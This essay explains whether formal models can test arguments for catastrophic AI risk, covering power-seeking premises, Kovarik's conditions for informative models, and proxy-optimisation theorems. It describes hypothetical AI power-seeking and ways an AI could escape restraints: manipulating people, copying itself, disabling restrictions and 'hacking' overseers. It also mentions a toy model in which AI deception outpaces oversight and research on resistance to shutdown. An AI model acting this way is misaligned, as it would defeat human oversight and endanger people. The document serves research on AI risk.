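# Can formal game-theoretic models test arguments about AI catastrophic risk?

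## What are the arguments, and what would it mean to test one with a model?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. It was long a specialist subject, but it reached the general public in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go very badly, which is a different event from extinction. These are personal judgements, and the reasoning behind them is mostly in ordinary prose. Some critics and some supporters would like it stated as a formal model, which is a mathematical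 description of a situation that is precise enough to prove or compute conclusions from.

### Two arguments

The 2025 survey *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sorts extinction scenarios into two pathways. In the first, accidents or misuse of AI cause extinction, for instance when somebody uses it to design a lethal pathogen. In the second, which the survey treats as more prominent, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give a representative argument for the second pathway, with detailed reasons for each step. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

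1. The objective that people give to a powerful AI will be imperfect, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define exactly.
2. An agent that pursues an imperfect objective strongly has reason to take resources and change the world, because almost anything around it is potential material.
3. Enough of this harms or kills people, who need their bodies and their environment to live.
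4. Attempts to restrain the agent fail, because a sufficiently capable agent can find a way round them.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) quotes an example of this from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a future AI system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to run the trials. The instruction is a proxy, an imperfect objective that the AI pursues in place of true utility, which is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is by the standards of the people the AI is meant to serve. An AI whose objective differs from what its designers intended is misaligned. Access to human bodies is an instrumental goal, one the system pursues only as a means to something else. Many different final goals would give an AI reason to seek means of the same general kind, such as resources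 or its own survival.

Kovarik and colleagues take no side on whether the argument succeeds. Its conclusion concerns only what happens when an agent pursues almost any objective to the extreme, so it assumes unlimited optimisation power, the strength with which an agent can push the world toward outcomes that its objective ranks highly. It leaves open how much would be enough and whether anyone could build such an agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, also addresses those questions. It has six premises, any of which a reader could dispute. The first three are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. The other three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people,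 that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

A separate argument concerns competition between developers. Even if every developer would rather go slowly and test its systems well, all of them may cut corners because each expects to lose ground if a rival releases first. Competition also supports the argument about goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists competitive pressure among the reasons why imperfectly controlled agents could still be attractive to deploy.

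Testing the two arguments requires different mathematics. A model of the argument about careless developers needs several decision-makers, each reacting to what it expects the others to do. A model of the four-step argument can start by tracking a single agent and its surroundings over time.

### Games and sequential decisions

A game is a formal model in which two or more decision-makers, called players, choose actions, and each player's result depends on the others' choices. A strategy is a plan that specifies a player's action in every situation the player might face. If everyone acts only once, a strategy can be a single action. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is by a player's own standards.

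Two armed neighbours, A and B, must each decide at the same time whether to hold back or attack. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A attacks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium (often "Nash equilibrium", after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. To find the equilibria, go through the cells. If both hold back, each gets 3, and a player who switched to attacking would get 2, so neither has reason to switch. If both attack, each gets 1, and a player who alone switched to holding back would get 0, so again nobody switches. Neither of the other cells is stable. The lone attacker gets 2 but could have 3 by holding back, and the victim gets 0 but could have 1 by fighting. So there are two equilibria, peace and war, even though both players prefer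 peace. (If players may also choose at random there is one more, in which each attacks with probability one half.)

Which outcome A and B reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is then worth 3*p* to A, and attacking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. So even a neighbour that would much rather have peace will attack if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack.

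The result also depends on the numbers. If the lone attacker's payoff rises from 2 to 4, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so war is the only equilibrium. The table doesn't show whether 2 or 4 is right, or who A and B are. Determining that requires an interpretation, which is a statement of what each state or action in a formal model stands for in the real world. A could be a country or an AI whose operators are thinking about switching it off, and the arithmetic would be the same.

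The usual tool for modelling a single agent acting over time is a sequential decision model. Thorstad describes the standard kind, a Markov decision problem. It has a set of states that the world can be in, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy has the largest discounted sum of rewards. Imagine a machine that gets a reward of 1 for every step it works. At any point it can instead move to a finishing state, which gives a reward of 6 once, after which the machine is off for good and gets nothing. With a discount rate of 0.9, continuing to work is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the next step onward, and finishing is worth 6, so the best policy is never to finish. With a discount rate of 0.5, continuing to work is worth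 only 2, so the best policy is to finish at once. In both cases, the machine's behaviour follows entirely from the rewards and the discount rate, which somebody chose, and not from any attitude to being off.

### Why people want formal versions

The best-known demand for models came from the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. Cowen complained that nobody had produced a single model after some twenty years of serious discussion, and said, "Show us your models." The episode description, which Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, makes the milder claim that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. Theorists worried about AI also had their own reason to turn to mathematics. According to Thorstad, who criticizes their theorems about power-seeking, they began to offer these theorems because the informal arguments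 had failed to persuade.

A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offers some evidence that the prose literature has a problem. In September 2024 they searched two large indexes of academic journals, narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They looked for unstated assumptions but did not check whether each argument was valid, and they left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, where much of this debate takes place. They also did not ask for more mathematics. If anything, they think there is too much, because numerical models lend guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity". They also complain that almost none of the papers deal with the chips, money and politics on which AI development depends. A proof that answered Cowen could therefore leave all of their concerns unresolved.

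Some people doubt that Cowen's request makes sense. In *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor imagines going back ten million years and asking for a model, testable against data, of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, there was no trend to extrapolate, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. Anyone who saw the danger would have had to tell speculative stories about weapons. This seems right as a reply to someone who wants a forecast. It is a weaker reply to someone who wants to write down the assumptions and see what follows from them, which could have been done for the chimpanzees too. Another contributor did build a small model for AI, in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once the AI's skill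 at deception exceeds human oversight. By that contributor's account, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not evidence.

### Three meanings of "test"

Cowen and the model-builder wanted different things. Testing an argument may mean checking that its conclusion follows from its premises, showing that the outcome it describes is possible, or finding out whether its premises hold in our world. We can do the first with mathematics alone, and the second under stated assumptions, but we can't use mathematics alone to find out whether those assumptions are true.

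Evolutionary biologists have long used models to check the logic of verbal arguments. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) describes an example about altruism. Animals that help their neighbours to their own detriment can spread the genes for helping if those neighbours are relatives. For years biologists assumed, often without giving a reason, that altruism would evolve wherever animals stay close to their birthplace, since they then live among relatives. Then a simple mathematical model showed, without any new data, that competition between relatives exactly cancels the benefit of having them nearby. Even if every premise of the verbal argument is true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption, such as one about when animals disperse.

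The argument about AI also has steps that could fail. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that even if most goals make power useful, the argument for catastrophe needs two more significant premises: that it is hard to align an agent reliably before deploying it, and that superhuman agents seeking power could do catastrophic harm. Thorstad questions a related step. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person would rob a bank, because the person also cares about other people and about the law. Similarly, a theorem that power is useful to many agents does not show that they would disempower humanity to get it. If that further step cannot be supported, this argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

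One example is enough to show that something is possible. The game between A and B shows that two rational players can end up at war even though both prefer peace. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a blog post responding to Cowen's challenge, tries something similar with a textbook market. Each consumer starts with some goods, wants more of everything, and trades at market prices. One consumer is an AI, which can kill all the others before trading begins and take what they own. The post's theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI does so, and that no other equilibrium is better for it.

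The theorem is not surprising, and the post's author concedes that adding the option "feels almost like cheating". In this market, the AI can kill everyone without using any resources, and the attempt cannot fail. People own goods but produce none, an omission one commenter pointed out, so the AI gains nothing by keeping them alive. The model does show that ordinary economic assumptions contain nothing to protect the weaker party once a stronger one can take what it wants. The author says outright that the model does not address whether any AI will be able to do that.

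That question is about our world, and so are most of the premises in dispute. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* makes the split between formal argument and judgement unusually clear. Its author had already published a paper identifying six assumptions which together imply that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. The essay divides up the possible futures and estimates how probable each assumption is. The 35% comes from those judgements, and no proof could have supplied it. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* presents an economic model of how much to spend on prevention, in which the size of the risk is likewise an input. The recommended spending averages more than 8% of GDP across its simulations. That figure may be useful to a finance minister who already accepts the risk, but it doesn't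 test the argument for that risk.

There is some evidence about the premises, but its quality is uneven. Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, and it declined to infect anybody and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts a little against the crudest reading of the first step, on which an AI follows its instructions far too literally. It is weak evidence about how a far more capable agent, trained hard toward some goal, would act. Researchers have also looked for warning signs such as resistance to shutdown and the ability to self-replicate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such work gives evidence about component capabilities, rather than evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names a lack of detailed threat modelling as a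 key gap. Formal models might help with the premises indirectly here, by specifying what researchers would have to measure. As Kovarik and colleagues note, we should not test the extinction hypothesis by direct experiment unless we are already confident that it is false, and even less direct experiments typically require somebody to build powerful AI first.

So whether a model tests an argument depends largely on its assumptions. Servedio and colleagues distinguish critical assumptions, which are integral to the verbal argument, from logistical ones, which the modeller adds to keep the mathematics manageable. In biology, the assumption that a population is infinitely large is logistical and usually harmless. But if the critical assumptions do not match those of the verbal argument, the model tests a different argument, even if its proofs are sound.

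## What must a model contain before it can bear on the argument?

A model that leaves out what an argument depends on cannot test it. Kovarik and colleagues apply this principle to the four-step argument about imperfect objectives by asking what a model would need to contain before each step could be true or false in it. Their answers form a checklist for informative models, meaning models that can represent the process the argument describes and were built to be at least roughly accurate about it. Nearly all the models that computer scientists use fail the checklist. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that passed would be too complicated to analyse. If so, the lack of a convincing model would be little evidence about whether the danger is real.

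### A law about the limit

The hypothesis to be tested is Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, a drastic form of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school judged only on exam results, for instance, may end up teaching little except how to pass exams. The weak version of the hypothesis holds that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" leads to human extinction. "Virtually" allows for a few exceptions, such as the goal "switch yourself off now", which gives an AI nothing to pursue, or a perfect specification of human values, which somebody might achieve with enough effort.

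The law is weak because it concerns only the limit and, like the four-step argument, leaves open how much optimisation power would be enough. A quantitative version would relate the quality of the proxy and the strength of the agent to the outcome. A developer could use it to work out when further optimisation starts to make things worse, when the result becomes worse than having no AI, and when everybody dies. If those points are far apart, people would notice the problem in time to correct the proxy, but if they are close together, there might be no warning. Kovarik points out in *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of LessWrong posts, that a person can therefore accept the weak law and still think AI is safe in practice.

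The weak law is still much stronger than the claim that dangerous proxies exist. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy, but the proof does not show how likely training is to produce one.

### The rocket and the Moon

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. They agree to settle the matter with a model.

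They would need calculus to predict the flight, which neither of them knows and perhaps nobody in their world has invented. But a much cruder model might be enough to check Bob's argument, such as a flat drawing in which the Moon moves along a straight line. The drawing is wrong about gravity and the shape of the Moon's path, but it must include the Moon's motion, the directions in which the rocket and the Moon travel, and the time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position. A drawing with a fixed Moon is useless, because the rocket hits the Moon whether or not Bob is right.

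These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the Moon in the drawing moves but has no width, the drawing meets all of them and still can't show whether a rocket that arrives slightly late will hit the Moon's edge. Refuting Bob also wouldn't prove Alice right, since the rocket could miss for some other reason.

### The conditions

Kovarik and colleagues give a reason for each premise of the argument about AI and derive a necessary condition from each reason. They label the premises A1 to A4 and the necessary conditions NC1 to NC4. The last premise is that attempts to restrain the agent fail. It has four versions, one for each way of getting around a restriction.

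| Premise | Reason | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A1: people specify their values imperfectly | Ideas such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics | NC1: the things people care about are not basic elements of the model |
| A2: an imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings | Almost anything can serve as a resource | NC2: the agent can alter or dismantle virtually everything |
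| A3: enough disruption kills everyone | People depend on their bodies and their environment | NC3: some outcomes stand for human extinction |
| A4.1: the agent acts through others | It can direct people, and nudge governments or markets | NC4.1: other agents or powerful optimising processes react flexibly to it |
| A4.2: the agent acts through tools or copies | A restriction on one agent need not bind its successors | NC4.2: the agent can copy itself |
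| A4.3: the agent disables the restriction | Every restriction is part of the physical world | NC4.3: restrictions exist inside the model |
| A4.4: the agent does something nobody foresaw | People don't know all of physics or everything that follows from it | NC4.4: the model has dynamics unknown to the agent's designer |

A model needs NC1, NC2 and NC3 but only one of the four versions of NC4, because the argument holds if one way around the restrictions works.

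The condition on human values (NC1) rules out the most tempting simplification, which is to give the agent two actions, "help" and "harm". The designer could then tell the agent to help without facing the difficulty of saying what helping consists of. The condition that the agent can dismantle things (NC2) rules out most virtual worlds, because they contain many objects that nobody can break.

The authors illustrate the ways round a restriction with an imaginary power-seeking robot that is useful for answering hard questions. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might promise somebody control of the Earth in exchange for carrying out its instructions (A4.1). It might upload its code to a nearby computer (A4.2), rub out the chalk (A4.3), or discover some way to "hack" a human overseer that nobody thought possible (A4.4). If a modeller instead writes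 the rules of the game so that the robot has no move that crosses the circle, the robot stays inside by definition.

Two more requirements apply to every argument. The first, NC0, is that the modeller designed or chose the model mainly to represent its subject reasonably accurately. An honest attempt at rough accuracy is enough. The rules of chess meet this condition as a model of two people playing chess, but not as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms. The condition is about how a model came to be, so nobody can check it by inspecting the model alone.

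The other requirement is called FS (inspired by "formally solvable"). An outstanding team of experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies for the goals of interest and prove rigorously that they are near-optimal. Toy problems and some variants of poker qualify. The authors keep this requirement separate from the conditions for being informative because a model that fails FS can still be a good place for experiments.

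The next table applies the whole list to four environments as models of AI risk. A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves. In this one, one square is a big red button that stands for human extinction. Minecraft is a computer game in which players dig up blocks and build with them. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a model of the Earth inside it.

| | Chess | Gridworld with red button | Earth built in Minecraft | Real world |
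|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC0: meant to be roughly accurate | No | No | No | Yes |
| NC1: human values not basic elements | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| NC2: almost everything can come apart | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| NC3: extinction can happen | No | Yes, by label | Yes | Yes |
| NC4: a way round restrictions | Arguably, through the opponent | No | No | Yes |
| FS: experts can solve it | No | Yes | No | No |

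Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, the Minecraft world would pass NC4.1 if it included characters that behave like people, because they would count as other agents. The bottom row matters more, because it shows that chess is already too hard to solve even though it is far too simple to represent a catastrophe. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has proved what best play from the opening position is.

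### Extinction on a board of squares

A formal model can be as abstract as an agent moving between squares, so it needs a way to specify which of its states count as extinction. Kovarik does this with an interpretation, a map φ that sends each state ω of the model to a state φ(ω) of the real world. The state ω is extinction-level if everyone on Earth is dead in φ(ω). A goal ranks the model's states from worst to best, and it is dangerous if, from some point in the ranking upward, every state is extinction-level. In a finite model, this means that all the top-ranked states are extinction-level. The law holds in a model if the set of dangerous goals is "large".

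Much depends on what "large" means, which Kovarik leaves open. If a gridworld has nine squares, one of them the button, and every strict ranking of the squares is a possible goal, the button comes top in one ninth of the rankings, so dangerous goals are rare. If eight of the nine squares instead stand for extinction, eight ninths of the goals are dangerous, although the agent and the board are unchanged. A designer can still easily avoid disaster by naming the one safe square. This suggests that "large" should mean that safe goals are hard to specify rather than that they are rare. Kovarik's tentative guess about the real world has this form: any non-trivial goal, short of full human values, that humanity could write down if doing so were its top priority for five years would be dangerous.

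A reader of the series objected that literal extinction is an odd outcome to study, because whether an AI that had taken over would kill everyone depends on questions that are very hard to reason about, such as whether a distant alien civilisation would bargain to have human minds preserved. The reader suggested instead studying something like a better-than-even chance that AI kills over a billion people. Kovarik replied that such a disaster might still leave people in control of the future, and that the choice of outcome hardly affects which properties a model needs. The reply seems right for most of the list. But another reader pointed out that if extinction is meant literally, the list is missing a condition, because the model would also have to represent the powers that the AI expects to bargain with.

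Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, do without an extinction label. They place an AI's expected performance *V*, in true utility, on a scale between two reference values. The baseline value *B* is what people can expect if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value *O* is what they can expect if the state of the world has nothing to do with their preferences, as when something picks each state at random. (Formally, the sequence of states is independent of true utility and has the probability distribution that the shortest computer program can describe.) For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

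*V* ≤ η*O* + (1 − η)*B*.

This requires only that people do no better with the AI than without it when η = 0, but when η = 1 it requires that the AI has undone everything that made their world better than an arbitrary one.

The authors work this out in a gridworld where people want the state to be near one square and far from another. People have already moved it close to the good square, and without the AI it would tend to get closer. With the authors' numbers, *B* is about 7.8 and *O* is exactly 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is half-catastrophic. They admit that no path across the grid would look like a catastrophe to anyone. Minecraft is a better example, because a world of randomly chosen blocks almost certainly contains no city. The fall from *B* to *O* is then the loss of everything the players have built and would have gone on to build.

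In an early version of another paper, they used a different lower reference point, roughly the result that a maximally competent agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They now call that definition problematic because it is valid only if such an agent would do great damage, which is close to what the argument is supposed to establish. The new definition avoids this problem, but it measures a loss within a model, and connecting that loss to anything in the world still requires interpretation.

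### The conjecture that simple models are always safe

Kovarik conjectures that the law fails in any model that is both roughly accurate and simple enough to analyse. To put extinction into a formal model, the modeller has to describe the states that count as extinction. A designer inside the model can then use the same description to give the AI a huge penalty for reaching any of those states. In the gridworld, penalising the red button is enough. A similar remedy works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where an AI neglects whatever its proxy leaves out. The designer can reward the AI according to whichever of the listed attributes is lowest. We have no such list for the real world, so the ease of avoiding catastrophe in these models doesn't show that it would be easy to avoid in reality.

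This is an observation about the models Kovarik had looked at, in a search that Kovarik describes as not very thorough. It is not a theorem, and it could hardly become one until "roughly accurate", "simple" and "large" are defined. Without the accuracy requirement, the conjecture is false, because one could interpret every state of a model as the Earth exploding. Kovarik also gives a subtler counterexample in which each state is an infinite string of digits. One string, chosen at random, stands for utopia and all the others stand for extinction, so a designer would have to write down infinitely many digits to specify the safe outcome.

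The reasoning behind the conjecture also assumes that the designer inside the model knows everything the modeller knows, but a modeller can write a model in which the designer knows less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does this by treating true utility as random and measuring how much information the proxy carries about it. Under the paper's conditions, almost any goal that depends only on outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information.

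Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on the main theorem's assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under that assumption, learning that one future is good gives the AI no information about a future that differs from it in a single detail. Human preferences are not like that. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, but the groups are still independent, so good outcomes are scattered without pattern, much as in the example with the digits. The result shows that a model can make safe goals hard to specify and remain simple enough to analyse, but it is less clear that this model is accurate enough to count against Kovarik.

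### Does the conjecture protect the argument from refutation?

If every model simple enough to analyse is too simple to show the danger, people who believe in the danger can dismiss any model in which things go well. Sceptics will not be reassured to see that Kovarik lists usefulness for advocacy first among the aims of the series.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that if it is, researchers would by now have had an 80% chance of demonstrating it with a rigorous model. If the danger is not real, they would certainly have failed. Since they have failed, the probability should fall to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. Now suppose that the conjecture is right and the chance of a demonstration was only 2% even if the danger is real. The failure then lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.8%. The conjecture removes a reason for doubt, but it cannot raise the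 probability above the initial 10%. It is an equal problem for anyone who hopes to prove that a powerful AI is safe, since that proof would also need a model that is both accurate and simple enough to analyse.

### What AI mathematicians could change

FS depends on what experts can prove, which may have changed since Kovarik and colleagues wrote in 2024. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. AI tools are already making small contributions to this field too, and Marklund and colleagues credit them with key ideas for one of the proofs in their appendix. These advances raise the question of whether FS is still an obstacle.

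The obstacle has become weaker where it is a shortage of ingenuity or patience. Alice and Bob were stuck because they had no calculus, which somebody could invent for them. Each condition on the list makes a model more complex, and a machine that can check its own steps is well suited to long proofs with many cases. Models that no human team could have analysed in 2024 may now satisfy FS.

Other models are hard to solve because they need so much computation. Finding an equilibrium, even in a game with two players, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Planning is harder still for an agent that sees only part of the world, as every real agent does. Over a limited number of steps, it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Over an unlimited number of steps, some versions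 of the problem have no algorithm that solves every case. Better mathematics cannot remove these limits, but they apply to whole families of problems, and a particular model may be much easier than the hardest one in its family.

We can also prove facts about best play without finding it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and a draw is impossible. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. The proof holds even for boards too large for any computer to find the winning moves. Similarly, the catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues covers the best policy for a proxy without anyone having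 to compute it. FS is therefore stricter than necessary. A rigorous argument needs some provable fact about what strong agents do, which can be much less than a full solution.

Mathematics cannot correct an inaccurate model. A computer could verify the proof that eight ninths of the goals in the relabelled gridworld are dangerous, but we would learn nothing about AI from it, because nobody had a reason for labelling the squares that way. Better provers do, however, let researchers work with richer models that have fewer simplifications made only for convenience.

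### Taking the argument apart

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the question may split into parts that researchers can study separately in manageable models. Splitting it helps critics of the argument more than defenders. A defender who shows in one model that values are hard to specify, and in another that agents have an incentive to seize resources, has not shown that the two occur together. But the argument needs all of its first three premises, so a critic has to refute only one. To challenge the claim that imperfect goals lead agents to disrupt their surroundings, a critic could build a roughly accurate model in which agents can take almost anything apart but mostly have no reason to. A defender could not dismiss this model merely because it lacks humans or a chalk circle.

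## When does pursuing an incomplete objective make things worse?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) isolates one part of the argument, the step from an imperfect objective to actual harm. It models the simplest kind of imperfection, an objective that leaves something out. Its opening example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his wish made no exception for food. But omissions are often harmless. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport doesn't mention staying alive, but nearly always arrives safely. The model is meant to determine when an omission causes harm.

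### A world with a budget

A state of the world in this model is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Raising any attribute raises both true utility and cost, and only states within a fixed budget are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A person gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI) a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the budget allows. The person knows nothing about the route it will take.

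The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four scores. Attention and screen space are scarce, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for a proxy made of revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it started. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of attributes. If no score can be negative, the best state has a score of 5 for each attribute, for a total of 20. Maximizing the sum of revenue and engagement instead gives about 7.1 for each of them and 0 for the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

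The zeros follow from the paper's first theorem, which has a short proof. Suppose the robot has maximized the proxy while some unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. The robot could then use those resources to raise a mentioned attribute and increase the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum. Therefore, if the world settles into a state where the proxy is at its maximum, every unmentioned attribute must be at its floor.

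The proof depends on the shared budget, not on any hostility in the robot. Raising any attribute uses more of the budget, so everything people value takes up resources that the robot could use elsewhere. If polluting the air freed no resources, the robot would have no reason to pollute it. This is one difference between Midas and the taxi passenger, since harming the passenger doesn't help a driver reach the airport.

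### Two attributes, with numbers

The theorem doesn't yet show that anyone ends up worse off. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this gap with a world of two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below 0, and a state is affordable if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state splits the budget equally, so 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is *x* alone, the robot ends with *y* = 0 and 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and true utility are both about 4.25.

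This outcome leaves people 1.75 worse off if they started from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but 0.25 better off if they started from (2, 2), which is worth 4. The next table shows one possible route from (3, 3), in which the robot first spends the unused part of the budget and then starts taking from beauty.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
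| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, but true utility improves only while some of the budget is unused. After that, each unit of beauty the robot gives up adds less happiness than the one before, falling from 0.42 units for the first to 0.08 for the last.

Neth distinguishes two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the difference in utility between the best possible state and the state that pursuing the proxy leads to, here about 2.4. It is also the most utility that people should be willing to give up to find out how to maximise what they really want. Actual proxy loss is the utility lost between the starting state and the final state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Pursuing a proxy can therefore be better than doing nothing even when it falls well short of the best possible state.

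### How bad can it get?

The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which there is no limit to the damage. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every level of true utility *u*, the set of all states worth at least *u* that people have the resources to reach, ignoring the floors, is compact. A set of this kind is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if the world changes enough in any direction, it ends up in a state that is either out of reach or worth less than *u*.

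The theorem is that Compactness is necessary and sufficient for a general guarantee: for every level *u*, every incomplete proxy and every attribute that the proxy omits, a low enough floor under that attribute ensures that optimisation eventually brings true utility down to *u* or lower.

Compactness leads to disaster because it limits how high the proxy can go while true utility stays at or above *u*. The feasible states with true utility of at least *u* form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in that set. If the floor is low enough, the robot can raise the proxy further from there by taking a little more from an unmentioned attribute and using it to increase a mentioned one. The states with the highest proxy values therefore all have true utility below *u*.

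Neth's two-attribute world satisfies Compactness. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so a state worth at least *u* can't have much less than *u* − 4.32 of either. If the floor on beauty drops from 0 to −1, the robot ends near (4.29, −1), which is worth 3.29, so even people who started at (2, 2) end up worse off. With a floor of −100, the final state is worth about −96.

Compactness fails when a trade stays worthwhile forever. Neth gives an example in which two attributes exchange one for one (*x* + *y* can be at most 5) and people's true utility is *x* + 2*y*. A robot told to maximise *y* gives up *x* without end, but each unit of *x* given up yields a unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so people's utility keeps rising. A robot told to maximise *x* would still do great harm. The failure of Compactness means only that some incomplete proxy escapes the guarantee.

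Diminishing returns are the usual reason for Compactness to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if each attribute's cost and benefit are independent of the other attributes, every unit costs at least some fixed amount, and the benefit of spending a little more on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. The third condition is plausible for most things people want. The first is harder to accept because, for example, the value of food depends on whether there is anybody to eat it.

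### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that Compactness is the wrong condition for two opposite reasons. The first is that it is too weak, because it can hold when the proxy does no harm. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies it, yet the robot leaves people better off because beauty can't fall below 0. The theorem shows that the proxy would be ruinous if the floors were low enough, but they might not be that low in our world.

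It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose nothing can be worse than −10. Then every state is worth at least −10, and if we ignore the floors, the feasible states extend downward without limit. But a limit on how bad things can get doesn't make a proxy safe. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), an S-shaped function that squeezes true utility between 0 and 1 without changing how states rank. The robot does what it did before, and people who started at (3, 3) still end up in a state they like less. This objection matters especially for the argument about extinction, because anyone who thinks human extinction is the worst possible outcome has a utility function with a lower limit.

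Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every possible state that maximizes true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. By the first theorem, optimizing the proxy pushes all the unmentioned attributes to their floors, so it can't lead to a best state. Neth defends the condition by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed sum, where a fair settlement would not leave every absent party with nothing.

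Minimal Balance can fail even when Compactness holds. For example, if *x* takes eight times as many resources as before and each unit of *y* counts double, the best state has no *x*, and a robot told to maximise only *y* will reach it. Leaving something out of the objective does no harm if people would have chosen to do without it.

Actual Balance requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. Together with the first theorem, this condition proves that pursuing the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are today. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

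Both conditions also require less agreement about true utility. Minimal Balance requires people to agree only on which states are best, while Actual Balance requires them to agree on a ranking of the states, which can be incomplete. Neither depends on how much better one state is than another.

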